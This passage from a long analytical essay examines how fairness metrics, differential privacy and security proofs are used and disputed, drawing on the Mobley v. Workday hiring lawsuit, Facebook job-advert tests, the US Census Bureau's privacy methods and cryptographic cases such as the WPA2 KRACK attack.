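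US employment law mainly binds employers, and Workday argued that it only supplies software. In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue on an agency theory. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) holds that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has given it a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting candidates. Judge Rita Lin imagined a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who used the tool unknowingly would not be liable for intentional discrimination, and without agency liability neither would the vendor. She dismissed the claim that Workday itself meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims continue.

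Mobley had no impact ratio, but the judge found that the number and timing of his rejections, together with his allegations about biased training data, made a disparity plausible, which is all a complaint needs at the pleading stage.

The applicants' rejections are a good reason to examine the records, but they are weak evidence of what the records would show. The applicants cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is roughly 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance independently, someone who sent 100 would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. Among 100,000 people who each sent 100 applications, about 37 would get none. This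 would happen more often to applicants who aim too high.

### The vendor's AI and the employer's own criteria

The 2024 order also limits the agency theory. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

Judge Lin applied the same distinction in May 2025, when she allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join his age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. It excludes anyone screened only on criteria the employer chose. Members can seek an injunction without showing that they were qualified, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications could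 still affect any damages.

The order leaves the parties to work out what counts as a recommendation. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature rates an applicant's fit for a job as strong, good, fair or low. Suppose it rates 20 of 100 older applicants strong and 40 good, and 30 of 100 younger applicants strong and 35 good. If only "strong" counts as a recommendation, the impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. If "good" counts as well, it is 60/65, or 0.92. The definition the parties choose could therefore determine whether a disparity appears.

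Workday also objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers. The judge replied that the applicants could try to prove a net effect across all the employers, and that Workday could later present evidence that its system does not work uniformly. The applicants can therefore bring one case instead of thousands, but they need a gap large enough to still appear when results are averaged across employers. Averaging can hide harm in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data.

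### Who has to hand over the records

To test the claim, the applicants need to know how the software scored people of different ages, races and sexes. They asked for Workday's own bias tests and its customers' applicant data, but a magistrate judge refused both requests in May 2026.

Workday's bias tests were privileged because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The applicants pointed out that Workday had said publicly, in an "AI Fact Sheet", that it tests for bias. The judge held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore advertise that it checks for bias and withhold the results from people who say its product is biased.

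Under Workday's contracts, the applicant data belongs to the employers. Workday may release it if a court orders it to, but the judge held that this exception did not give Workday control of the data, because the company has no right to demand it. The applicants then argued that Workday possesses the data because it is stored on Workday's servers. In July the court rejected that argument too, because the data is in password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to open freely (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*). The applicants can still subpoena the employers, but Maatman and colleagues report that some of the third parties they tried told them to ask Workday.

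The judge did order Workday to give the applicants one kind of record, its reports on the make-up of its workforce, because the company uses its own hiring tools. These reports include the annual staff counts by race and sex that the EEOC has proposed to end.

### The hearing in March 2027

Other rulings have favored the applicants. In June 2026 the judge let their claims under California law proceed, and in July she refused Workday an early appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims about age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the applicants asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

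Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained does not include it. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

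Workday says that the applicants suing it describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing the two groups of employers could show whether the AI makes a difference. Suppose that 30 percent of younger applicants and 20 percent of older ones advance without the feature, and that 30 and 12 percent advance with it. If the employers were otherwise alike, the feature would account for only eight points of the 18-point gap. The applicants' accounts cannot provide these rates, because people join such a lawsuit after being rejected. The employers' records could, but the applicants have not been able to get them from Workday.

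Strydom concludes that employers cannot count on a vendor's tests to defend their decisions and need their own evidence.

### Facebook's job adverts

The Workday applicants have to reconstruct a metric from records that other people hold. The campaign group Global Witness produced its own by buying Facebook adverts that linked to real job vacancies. It asked Facebook to show them to adults in a given country, without specifying their sex. Facebook's software decided who saw each advert, and its reporting page for advertisers broke down the audience by sex.

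When the group ran this test in Britain in 2021, men made up 96 percent of the people who saw an advert for mechanics and 75 percent of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95 percent of those who saw an advert for nursery nurses and 77 percent of those who saw one for psychologists. If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the adverts, a woman's chance of seeing the mechanic advert was 4/96 of a man's, an impact ratio of about 0.04. Facebook's audience is not exactly half women, but no realistic split would explain a ratio that low.

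The group repeated the test in other countries, including the Netherlands and France, where it worked with women's organisations to take the results to the national equality bodies. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch users. In October 2025 France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights authority, found indirect discrimination and recommended that Meta correct it. Meta disputed the French finding. Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would.

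In these cases outsiders used a metric against a company, which complicates the view that metrics mainly serve the organisations that publish them. European equality law helped, because once a complainant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to show that there was none or that it had a sufficient justification. The outsiders could therefore rely on figures that did not show how the software works or why it favoured one sex. Meta might say that men click on mechanic adverts more often, but this explains the pattern without justifying it, since a woman who never sees a vacancy cannot apply.

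The organisations also did not need to find a woman who had missed a particular advert, and such a woman could hardly have known she had missed it. Workday's critics, by contrast, must show that its AI scored them. A weakness of the organisations' method is that it depends on a reporting page that Meta controls, and no employer sells rejected applicants a similar view of its screening results.

### Who decides which metric counts

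An equality body chooses a comparison after someone complains. Financial supervisors and standards bodies can influence the choice before a company builds anything.

In their discussion paper, Chhun and colleagues leave the choice of fairness metric largely to banks and insurers. Each family of metrics expresses a different idea of fairness, and they ask each firm to state which it has chosen and what it gives up in accuracy or inclusion. They treat this as a decision for the whole institution, including senior management, not just the people who build the models. They offer guidance on metrics, thresholds and statistical uncertainty but say that these choices "cannot be entirely standardised". The paper is open to consultation and is not the supervisor's official position.

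The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC opened their draft standard on managing bias in AI systems, prEN 18283, for public comment in October 2026. The text may still change. If the bodies adopt it and the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act that it covers. Companies could still comply in another way, but would have to show that they meet those requirements. Following the draft does not give a company that presumption, and even a finished standard would not settle whether a system breaks equality law.

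Critics object that standards bodies end up settling questions of value. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that much of the real rule-making under the AI Act would happen in private standards bodies, where consumer and rights groups have little influence. Taking part requires technical knowledge and months of meetings, which a large company can pay for more easily than a tenants' union can. A choice between equal selection rates and equal error rates may then look to the public like a technical requirement, although it determines who bears the system's mistakes.

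This objection also applies to the French approach, which moves the choice from a committee to a bank's management. Loan applicants have no vote in either, though a public consultation at least gives them a text to criticise.

### Systems built for dispute

*Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, collects proposals from earlier research for making room for disagreement in a system's design. These include a way to request human review, explanations people can use to challenge a decision, and tools that let outsiders examine the system's behaviour. Designers would also involve people who disagree with them during development. These features mostly help people whose complaints can't be resolved with a metric, and they work only if the reviewer has the time and authority to change a decision.

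Users can also audit a system together. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how people notice odd behaviour, compare examples and test their suspicions in public. In 2020 Twitter users posted pictures that each contained a Black face and a white one, and found that the automatic preview often cropped out the Black face. Twitter's own larger tests confirmed the problem and measured a 4 percent departure from equal treatment in favour of white faces. The company then stopped automatically cropping most pictures.

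Anyone could repeat the cropping test within minutes, but a job applicant sees only their own rejection, not other applicants' scores. Community audits of hiring software would therefore need applicants to pool their results or a law to open the records.

### Auditing power as well as parity

Access to records would still not let people dispute what a system is for. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, propose that audits of important systems also cover four matters:

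- who defined the problem, which alternatives they considered, and what would happen without automation
- who controls the data, the model and the contracts, and whether a public body can switch supplier
- who gets the benefits and savings, and who bears the errors, delays and costs of appeal
- who can challenge a decision, and whether they can reach a person able to correct it

Their main example is the health-cost algorithm, which predicted cost well, but cost was the wrong outcome to predict. They overstate what a better target would have achieved, because they cite the simulated share of Black patients rather than the lower share that a working model reached. Their point still holds with the lower figure, since an audit that accepted cost as the target would have missed the problem.

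One objection is that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to elected officials. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not set policy, but reply that a system's objective is already a policy choice and that an audit can record who made it. They would add the test to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews rather than create a new regulator.

Filling in a form about who has power does not redistribute that power. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before anyone deploys it, but do not explain who would speak for a community or what should happen if it refuses. Amsterdam consulted its benefit recipients and could have filled in most of the form truthfully. The proposal would probably help most where it changes contracts. If employers bought hiring software only on terms that allowed independent testing by age, race and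 sex, future applicants would not face the gap in the records that Mobley's lawyers faced.

### A standard that firms can meet

Companies can reasonably reply that they have no settled standard to comply with if every fairness claim stays open to dispute. A bank that equalises error rates may face a complaint about selection rates, and the impossibility theorems mean that it often cannot satisfy both. Chhun and colleagues report that banks and insurers at workshops held by the French supervisor in 2025 wanted public authorities to explain more clearly and precisely how to apply the fairness rules. Uncertainty can also hurt the people the rules protect if it leads firms to test less or to route every test through their lawyers.

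This is a strong argument for fixed duties, but it does not require a fixed definition of fairness. A regulator can tell a firm exactly which records to keep, which results to publish for each group, whom to give access for testing and how quickly to answer an appeal. The firm can then know whether it has complied. Whether a remaining gap between groups is justified can stay open to challenge, as in disparate impact law, where employers have long had to defend practices case by case.

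Leaving that question open prolongs the uncertainty for both sides. Mobley filed his lawsuit in February 2023, and nearly four years later neither he nor Workday has a ruling on whether the software discriminates.

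## Privacy: mathematical guarantees and the US census dispute

An impact ratio describes one set of past decisions, and the next set may differ. Some privacy claims rest on stronger evidence because a mathematical proof covers every data set an organisation might hold. The best-known proofs concern differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from published statistics. The US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census, and in June 2026 the government banned the Bureau from using it in future statistics.

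### A limit on what one record can change

An organisation that uses differential privacy adds random noise to its figures before publishing them. Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024), in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, give the exact definition. Let A be the randomised procedure that turns a database into published figures. Let D and D′ be any two databases that differ by one record, and O any set of possible outputs. Then A is ε-differentially private if

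Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O].

Adding or removing one person's record must not change the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection but needs more noise.

Suppose an attacker knows that six people live on a census block and wants to know whether Alice lives there too. The true count is 7 if she does and 6 if she does not. The agency adds a random whole number, positive or negative, with each step further from zero e^ε times less likely, and publishes the result, 7.

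| ε | e^ε | Chance of publishing 7 if Alice lives there | Chance of publishing 7 if she does not | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 10 people |
| 1 | 2.7 | 46% | 17% | 0.9 people |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.99% | 0.0045% | Almost none |

If the attacker initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that Alice lives there, the published 7 raises that probability to 52 percent when epsilon is 0.1 and to 73 percent when it is 1. When epsilon is 10, the attacker can be almost certain that she lives there.

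The limit also composes, so an agency can add up the privacy loss from several releases. Two releases, each with an epsilon of 0.5, have a combined epsilon of at most 1 because the ratios multiply. An agency can therefore set a total, called a privacy-loss budget, and divide it among its tables. The proof holds whatever else the attacker knows and however powerful their computers are.

### What the definition leaves out

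Differential privacy limits what someone can learn about Alice from her own record, but not what they can infer about her from knowledge about groups. In Nanayakkara and Hullman's example, most residents of Alice's area belong to one racial group, so anyone can guess her race with high confidence. Preventing all such inferences would also prevent most research.

The definition also does not cover whether an organisation should collect the data. Nanayakkara and Hullman warn policymakers against letting differential privacy justify invasive data gathering. Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek (2018) wrote in *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* that Google, Apple and Microsoft used the technique to increase public acceptance of their data collection.

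The definition also does not restrict what an agency does with the original records. *Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2026; first published in 2022) recounts that officials used census data in efforts to imprison Japanese Americans during the Second World War. After the 2000 census, the Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security special tables on Arab Americans. Noise would hardly have changed a count of several thousand people, so a differentially private version could have been about as useful to the department.

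The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity addresses such cases. On her account, people have privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Whether a flow follows those norms depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it moves. A family doctor can send a patient's exact diagnosis to a specialist, without added noise, and not violate privacy. Giving the tables on Arab Americans to a security agency may violate the norms under which people answered the census, no matter how small epsilon is.

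Contextual integrity covers more of what people mean by privacy, but it is harder to apply. People disagree about its norms because privacy is an essentially contested concept, and no proof can show that an agency has followed those norms.

### Why the Bureau changed its method

Federal law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that would let someone identify a particular person's data, but the Bureau publishes billions of statistics from each census. In 2003 computer scientists proved that anyone with enough statistics about a database can reconstruct the individual records if the statistics are sufficiently accurate.

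Since 1990 the Census Bureau had relied heavily on swapping, which exchanges the records of unusual households with those of households in nearby areas. The Bureau kept the details secret. Its *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* explains that even swapping's effect on accuracy had to stay confidential to preserve the protection. Researchers therefore could not correct their results for that effect. From hints in a Bureau presentation, boyd and Sarathy infer that the 2010 census swapped between 2 and 4 percent of records nationally.

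Bureau leaders suspected in 2010 that swapping was too weak, but had no time to replace it. They later brought in the economist John Abowd as chief scientist, and his team tested whether an attacker could reconstruct the 2010 records. The team's findings led the Bureau to announce in 2018 that it would use differential privacy.

### The privacy budget

The Bureau released several sets of demonstration data, made by running 2010 census records through versions of the new system. Critics usually took their error figures from these sets. The final 2020 redistricting data, which states use to draw voting districts, had a much larger privacy budget and therefore less noise.

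| Data | Epsilon for people | Epsilon for housing | Total | e^total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System test, 2018 | | | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Demonstration data before April 2021 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| Main demonstration data, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 200,000 |
| Final redistricting data | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 330 million |

The Census Bureau warned that the 2018 test data might be too inaccurate for any other use. *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget* (Census Bureau, 2021) gives the demonstration budgets, and the Census Bureau (2021) announced the final budget in June. The last column is approximate because the Bureau used a relaxed definition that lets the bound fail with a very small probability. Some figures, such as each state's total population, had no noise and fell outside the budget.

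According to Garfinkel and colleagues, the creators of differential privacy expected epsilons "much less than one". With a ratio of 330 million, an attacker could in principle go from a one-in-a-million guess to being more than 99 percent sure. The Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool* reported that the demographer Steven Ruggles, who had complained that earlier versions were inaccurate, now said the method's inventors would regard such a high epsilon as "pointless".

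The ratio is an upper limit on what an attacker could learn from all the tables together, and the real risk may be far lower. But the limit is too loose to show by itself that the data are safe, so the Bureau also needs evidence about how well particular attacks work, as it did with swapping.

No theorem determines the right epsilon. Garfinkel and colleagues describe how a Bureau committee set it for an earlier product. Members looked at graphs of privacy loss against accuracy, picked a value that gave enough accuracy, and tripled it so that researchers could make more releases without asking again.

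### Letters, a lawsuit and small populations

Hundreds of data users signed an early letter to the Bureau. According to boyd and Sarathy, the message of such protests was that the Bureau had no right to take the public's data away. Researchers also wrote to the director asking the Bureau to stop using differential privacy for the 2020 census, according to *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* (Snoke, Bowen and colleagues, 2023).

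Privacy researchers instead asked for the noisy counts from before the Bureau adjusted them to look like a list of real people, with no negative or fractional populations. Most of the complaints about quality concerned errors from this adjustment. With noise of the kind in Alice's example and an epsilon of 1, a block with no Native American residents would sometimes get a count of −1 or −2. Changing every negative count to zero leaves the positive errors in place and raises the average count from 0 to about 0.4, so a thousand such blocks would gain about 425 people who do not exist. If the state's total is fixed, the system has to remove the same number elsewhere, perhaps from a reservation.

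The Bureau worked on this bias through 2020 and 2021 and published files of the unadjusted counts in 2023. But according to *Noise, Numbers, and the New Normal for U.S. Census Data*, it refused a request from the National Congress of American Indians to leave noise out of the state-level figures for tribal areas. The Bureau presented its final settings as accurate for tribal areas.

The Census Bureau's accuracy target offered small groups little protection. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* explains that, in places with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within 5 percentage points of the enumerated figure at least 95 percent of the time. In a county that is 90 percent white and 4 percent Native American, the system could count every Native American resident as white and still meet the target,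 because the white share would rise only to 94 percent.

Alabama sued in 2021 to block the method. A federal court ruled for the government on procedural grounds, without deciding the technical questions, and the state later dropped the case. States then drew their districts with the noisy data.

### Ground truth and the "statistical imaginary"

Technical explanations did not settle the argument. From 47 interviews and four years of fieldwork, boyd and Sarathy conclude that the sides disagreed about what census data are, as well as how accurate they were. The Bureau's scientists saw the published tables as estimates, already affected by missed households, inferences about people who had not responded, and swapping. Many data users treated them as the real count.

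These beliefs affected the tests. Outsiders had no access to the confidential 2010 records, so they compared the demonstration data with published tables that contained errors from swapping. Suppose a block had 10 Black residents, swapping changed the published figure to 7, and the new system produced 9. An outsider would calculate an error of 2, while the Bureau would calculate an error of 1. The Bureau could not publicly correct the outsider's result without revealing how swapping had changed the published figure.

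One such comparison, by a Harvard team, suggested that the new method would harm redistricting. After boyd and Sarathy criticised it, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues replied in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2023) that their main goal had been to evaluate a policy. A mapmaker can reasonably ask how much a new method would change districts, but the answer does not show whether the old or the new figures are more accurate.

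The Bureau also added to the confusion by asking users to accept uncertainty while releasing data that looked like an exact count. It released the data in this form mainly because its other software needed individual records, but officials also expected negative or fractional counts of people to upset lawyers and judges. According to boyd and Sarathy, the dispute damaged a "statistical imaginary", a shared picture of the census as a neutral and objective count, on which public trust had depended. The Bureau's openness about noise made users doubt both the new data and the Bureau itself.

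This helps explain why more communication made many users angrier. It is less useful for explaining complaints about the adjustment for negative counts, which did bias the early data.

### The ban of 2026

On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead prefer coarsening (publishing less detail, for example by rounding or combining groups) and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that the ban also covers swapping, its earlier method.

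A department spokesperson said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its statistics, but did not respond to NPR's request for examples, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Abowd, who has left the Bureau, told NPR that coarsening would make redistricting data drastically less detailed and probably unusable for most mapmakers.

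Coarsening can also fail to protect confidentiality. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) describes a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To hide the individual businesses, the Bureau publishes only combined employment figures. Suppose these are 50 for North Bend, 25 for bottling across the county, and 55 for the two publicly owned businesses, which are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler. Adding the first and third figures and subtracting the second gives 80, which is twice the employment of North Bend's brewery, so the brewery employs 40 people. Rounding would make the answer less precise, but coarsening has no equivalent of a privacy budget for working out how much rounding is enough across all the Bureau's tables.

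Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy, argues that politics drove the order. She quotes a think tank founded by the White House budget director, which objected that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status. The budget office is now reviewing a citizenship question for 2030 (Hardy, *Counted*, 2026).

*Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that Bureau leaders said in August that they were not discontinuing any data products. The Bureau plans to release demonstration data for 2030 in mid-2027, and a later administration could revoke the order before the census. A separate lawsuit in Florida challenged the use of differential privacy in the 2020 results. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, judges dismissed it in February 2026 as too late and a refiled version in July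 for lack of standing, and the plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court.

### How people work with protected data

The Bureau published how its noise worked, so users could in principle account for it, which they could not do with swapping. It is less certain that they can do so in practice. Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025), in *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, gave 15 people with data science experience two versions of Wikipedia's page views by country, one with each count rounded up to the next 100 and the other differentially private.

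Participants understood rounding more easily but were better at devising simulations to estimate uncertainty when they used the differentially private data. With both versions, they struggled to estimate the uncertainty of a result that combined several figures. Several wrongly assumed that the differentially private data must protect privacy less because the data were more useful. The study is small and Wikipedia traffic is less political than the census, but people without this training would probably find the task harder.

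Snoke and colleagues found no effective differentially private methods for complex models that use survey weights, which adjust a sample to represent the population. Much federal data comes from weighted surveys, so differential privacy's success with simple counts does not show that it could replace every older method.

### Conflicts with fairness metrics

The same amount of noise distorts statistics about small groups more. An average error of 10 people barely changes a selection rate based on 500 of 1,000 applicants, but it makes a rate based on 5 of 10 applicants meaningless. An auditor who received only counts with heavy noise added might be unable to check how a tool treated the smallest groups.

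Privacy can also conflict with fairness in model training. In *On the Compatibility of Privacy and Fairness* (2019), Cummings and colleagues proved that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates for any usefully accurate classifier. Under differential privacy, changing the data can't make a possible result impossible, so a training procedure that can produce a given classifier from one data set must have some chance of producing it from any other. But a classifier with exactly equal error rates on one set of applicants will have unequal rates on some other set, unless it ignores their qualifications, for example by accepting everyone. The conflict largely disappears if the rates need only be approximately equal, with high probability, and there is enough data.

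Private training can make a model less fair, but it does not always do so. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that a common method, which limits each example's influence and adds noise, reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples. When De Oliveira and colleagues (2023) chose model designs suited to private training, gaps on standard fairness metrics more often shrank or barely changed than grew.

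### Which criticisms of fairness metrics apply

The framing trap applies to differential privacy, because a proof about published tables does not cover what officials do with the original records. The objection that choosing a threshold is a value judgement also applies, since an epsilon of 19.61 has no more mathematical justification than an impact ratio of 0.8.

How far the criticism about construct validity applies depends on what differential privacy is claimed to measure. It is a poor measure of privacy in Nissenbaum's sense, but a much better measure of whether the Bureau meets its narrower legal duty not to publish identifiable data. Fairness metrics have no comparably close match in US discrimination law, where a disparity may be justified.

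Other criticisms of formal metrics apply less strongly to differential privacy. Smart Check's bias changed when Amsterdam tried it on new applicants, but a differential privacy guarantee does not depend on who is in the data, as long as the software is correct and the proof's assumptions hold. For the same reason, a vendor cannot improve its epsilon by testing on a favourable sample. The guarantee can also make a compliance claim easier to contest. Ruggles could attack the Bureau's epsilon because the Bureau had published it, whereas outsiders had to infer the swapping rate from hints.

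## Security: what a proof establishes

Security proofs are conditional, like those for differential privacy, but attackers actively look for a condition that fails.

### The form of a security proof

A security proof shows that a system has a particular property, provided that certain assumptions hold and the attacker is limited in specified ways. According to *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019), researchers first specify the protocol (the steps and messages by which devices communicate) and define the attacker. They then state their assumptions, for example that nobody can quickly factor very large numbers, and prove that anyone who could break the protocol could also do what they assumed to be impossible. Finally, someone has to explain what the theorem means for people who use the system.

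That explanation can go wrong even when the proof is correct. Suppose an attack takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the proof converts it into a way of solving the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The tightness gap is

T′ε / (Tε′).

If the two probabilities are equal, the gap is 2^40, and the hard problem takes at least 2^128 steps, then the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^88 steps, about a trillion times fewer. Koblitz and Menezes describe a generator of random-looking bits whose designers had a theorem about very large keys. At a key size people discussed, under one of the best available estimates, the theorem guaranteed security only against attackers with a negative running time, so it ruled out no real attack.

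### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker wants and can do. The examples in this table come from Koblitz and Menezes.

| Part of the threat model | A typical assumption | How reality can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The attacker wants to break one particular user's security. | The attacker may be satisfied with any of n users, and some attacks are then n times faster. |
| Access | The attacker sees and alters messages. | The attacker may also measure a device's timing or power use, or study its error messages. |
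| Computing power | Forging a signature takes about 2^128 operations. | In 2019 researchers found a way to forge one scheme's signatures in 2^95. |

The description of the system can be wrong too. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key, and in one mode the owner checks that both display the same six-digit number. In 2009 the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell published a proof that this mode was secure. Nine years later Biham and Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. In Lindell's model, the displayed number depended on both coordinates of each value the devices exchanged, but in the real protocol it depended on only one, so comparing the numbers could not reveal a change to the other.

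A small error in how a fairness metric describes the applicants will often cause only a small error in describing the outcome, but a threat model that omits one of the attacker's abilities may offer no protection at all, because the attacker needs only one way in.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 is a protocol that protects most Wi-Fi connections. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router, called a handshake, to establish a key. The two devices then use the key to encrypt their traffic. Researchers had analysed both parts:

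- In 2005 they proved that the handshake produces a key that stays secret, even if an attacker tampers with the messages.
- Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure if the key is secret and the device never uses the same counter value twice with that key.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset the counter, so its values repeated and the attacker could decrypt traffic. The attacker never learned the key, so the handshake still had every property the 2005 paper proved. That proof did not model when a device installs a key, and the encryption proofs assumed that counter values would not repeat.

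The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that apparently nobody had looked closely at the two parts joined together. He thinks the main reason is that the number of cases to check grows exponentially as a protocol gets more complex.

Repairing WPA2 was also difficult. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures with only an informal argument that they would work, and the standards body adopted a slightly different version. In 2018 the same two researchers bypassed both versions. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then presented the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks when the countermeasures are left out. Models of this type had traditionally assumed perfect cryptography, in which an attacker without the key can never decrypt anything. This one relaxed that assumption so that repeated counter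 values could weaken the encryption. Cremers and colleagues proved that certain countermeasures prevent the attacks. Their proof covers only the protocol's design, so it doesn't rule out errors that a phone maker introduces when writing the software.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often misleads people. They prefer the word "argument" to "proof" because people expect to be able to question an argument. A "proof" suggests certainty, and most non-specialists would never try to read one.

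Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, replied that cryptography needs rigour more than any other discipline. Attackers act after the designer has finished, and usually in ways the designer did not expect, so the designer's intuition is a poor guide. He wants designers to define their goals and assumptions clearly, then prove that the system meets the goals if the assumptions hold. He also thinks simple assumptions are easier to judge. Experts have a much better basis for judging whether some calculations are hard to reverse than whether a complicated new protocol is secure.

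The argument became angrier in 2007, when Koblitz, writing in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, called the idea of proving protocols secure "over-hyped". Boaz Barak replied in a *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* that security proofs are ordinary mathematical proofs, no more over-hyped than proofs in calculus. Goldreich, in a letter of the same title, said that flawed proofs show the need to check proofs carefully, and accused Koblitz of confusing a proof with what it proves. Katz (2007), in *The Koblitz Controversy*, objected to the article but granted that the earlier papers with Menezes made some valid points.

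The two sides disagree less about mathematics than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs rule out some kinds of attack, and that when a proof is hard to find, this can point to a real weakness. Goldreich also dislikes the phrase "provable security", because he thinks nobody should call a system secure without being able to establish that it is. They disagree mainly about what to trust when a proof and an expert's judgement conflict.

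The Wi-Fi case partly supports both sides. Vanhoef found the flaw by reading code, the kind of work that Koblitz and Menezes think proofs cannot replace. But informal reasoning about the repair then failed, and a more detailed proof gave better grounds for confidence.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea that anyone can prove a program correct, as MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use it in other work. A formal proof about a program, they said, is too long and tedious for this, so people can accept it only "as a pure act of faith".

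One critic replied that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, and that a "general election" cannot decide which. Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of mathematical methods in programming, called the paper a "political pamphlet from the middle ages". But he was defending short, elegant proofs written by people, and he accepted that communication is essential to mathematics.

A better answer to De Millo and colleagues is that a computer can check a proof that no person would read. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, describes a plan for a standard format that would let one laboratory's software check another's proofs. Checking a proof is generally much easier than constructing one. People would still have to trust the checker and the computer it runs on, but they could examine the checker closely and use it for many proofs.

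About a decade after the 1979 paper, the philosopher James Fetzer objected on different grounds, calling program verification a "category mistake" because a verified program still has to run on an imperfect physical machine, as Times Higher Education's *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* explains. The reviewer thought a working programmer would see this as hair-splitting. Fetzer's objection refutes the claim that a proof guarantees what a machine will do, but it doesn't rule out proving things about designs, since engineers can test the hardware separately. Cohn accepts that nobody can prove a physical chip correct, but still considers verification vital. While working on a microprocessor called VIPER, she had seen the problems caused by ignoring the distinction between a design and a physical chip.

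### VIPER, a chip sold as proved correct

Researchers at the UK Ministry of Defence's radar laboratory designed the VIPER chip in the 1980s for uses in which a failure could kill people. To make a proof manageable, they described the chip at four levels, from a short specification of what each instruction does down to the logic gates. The proof was meant to show that each description correctly implemented the one above it. This table shows what evidence existed in 1989, according to Cohn and MacKenzie.

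| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Designers' intentions to top-level specification | No proof is possible. The verification work found minor errors in the specification. |
| Top-level specification to major-state machine (the steps in each instruction) | A complete machine-checked proof of more than a million inferences |
| Top-level specification to block model (the main components) | An unfinished proof of more than seven million inferences |
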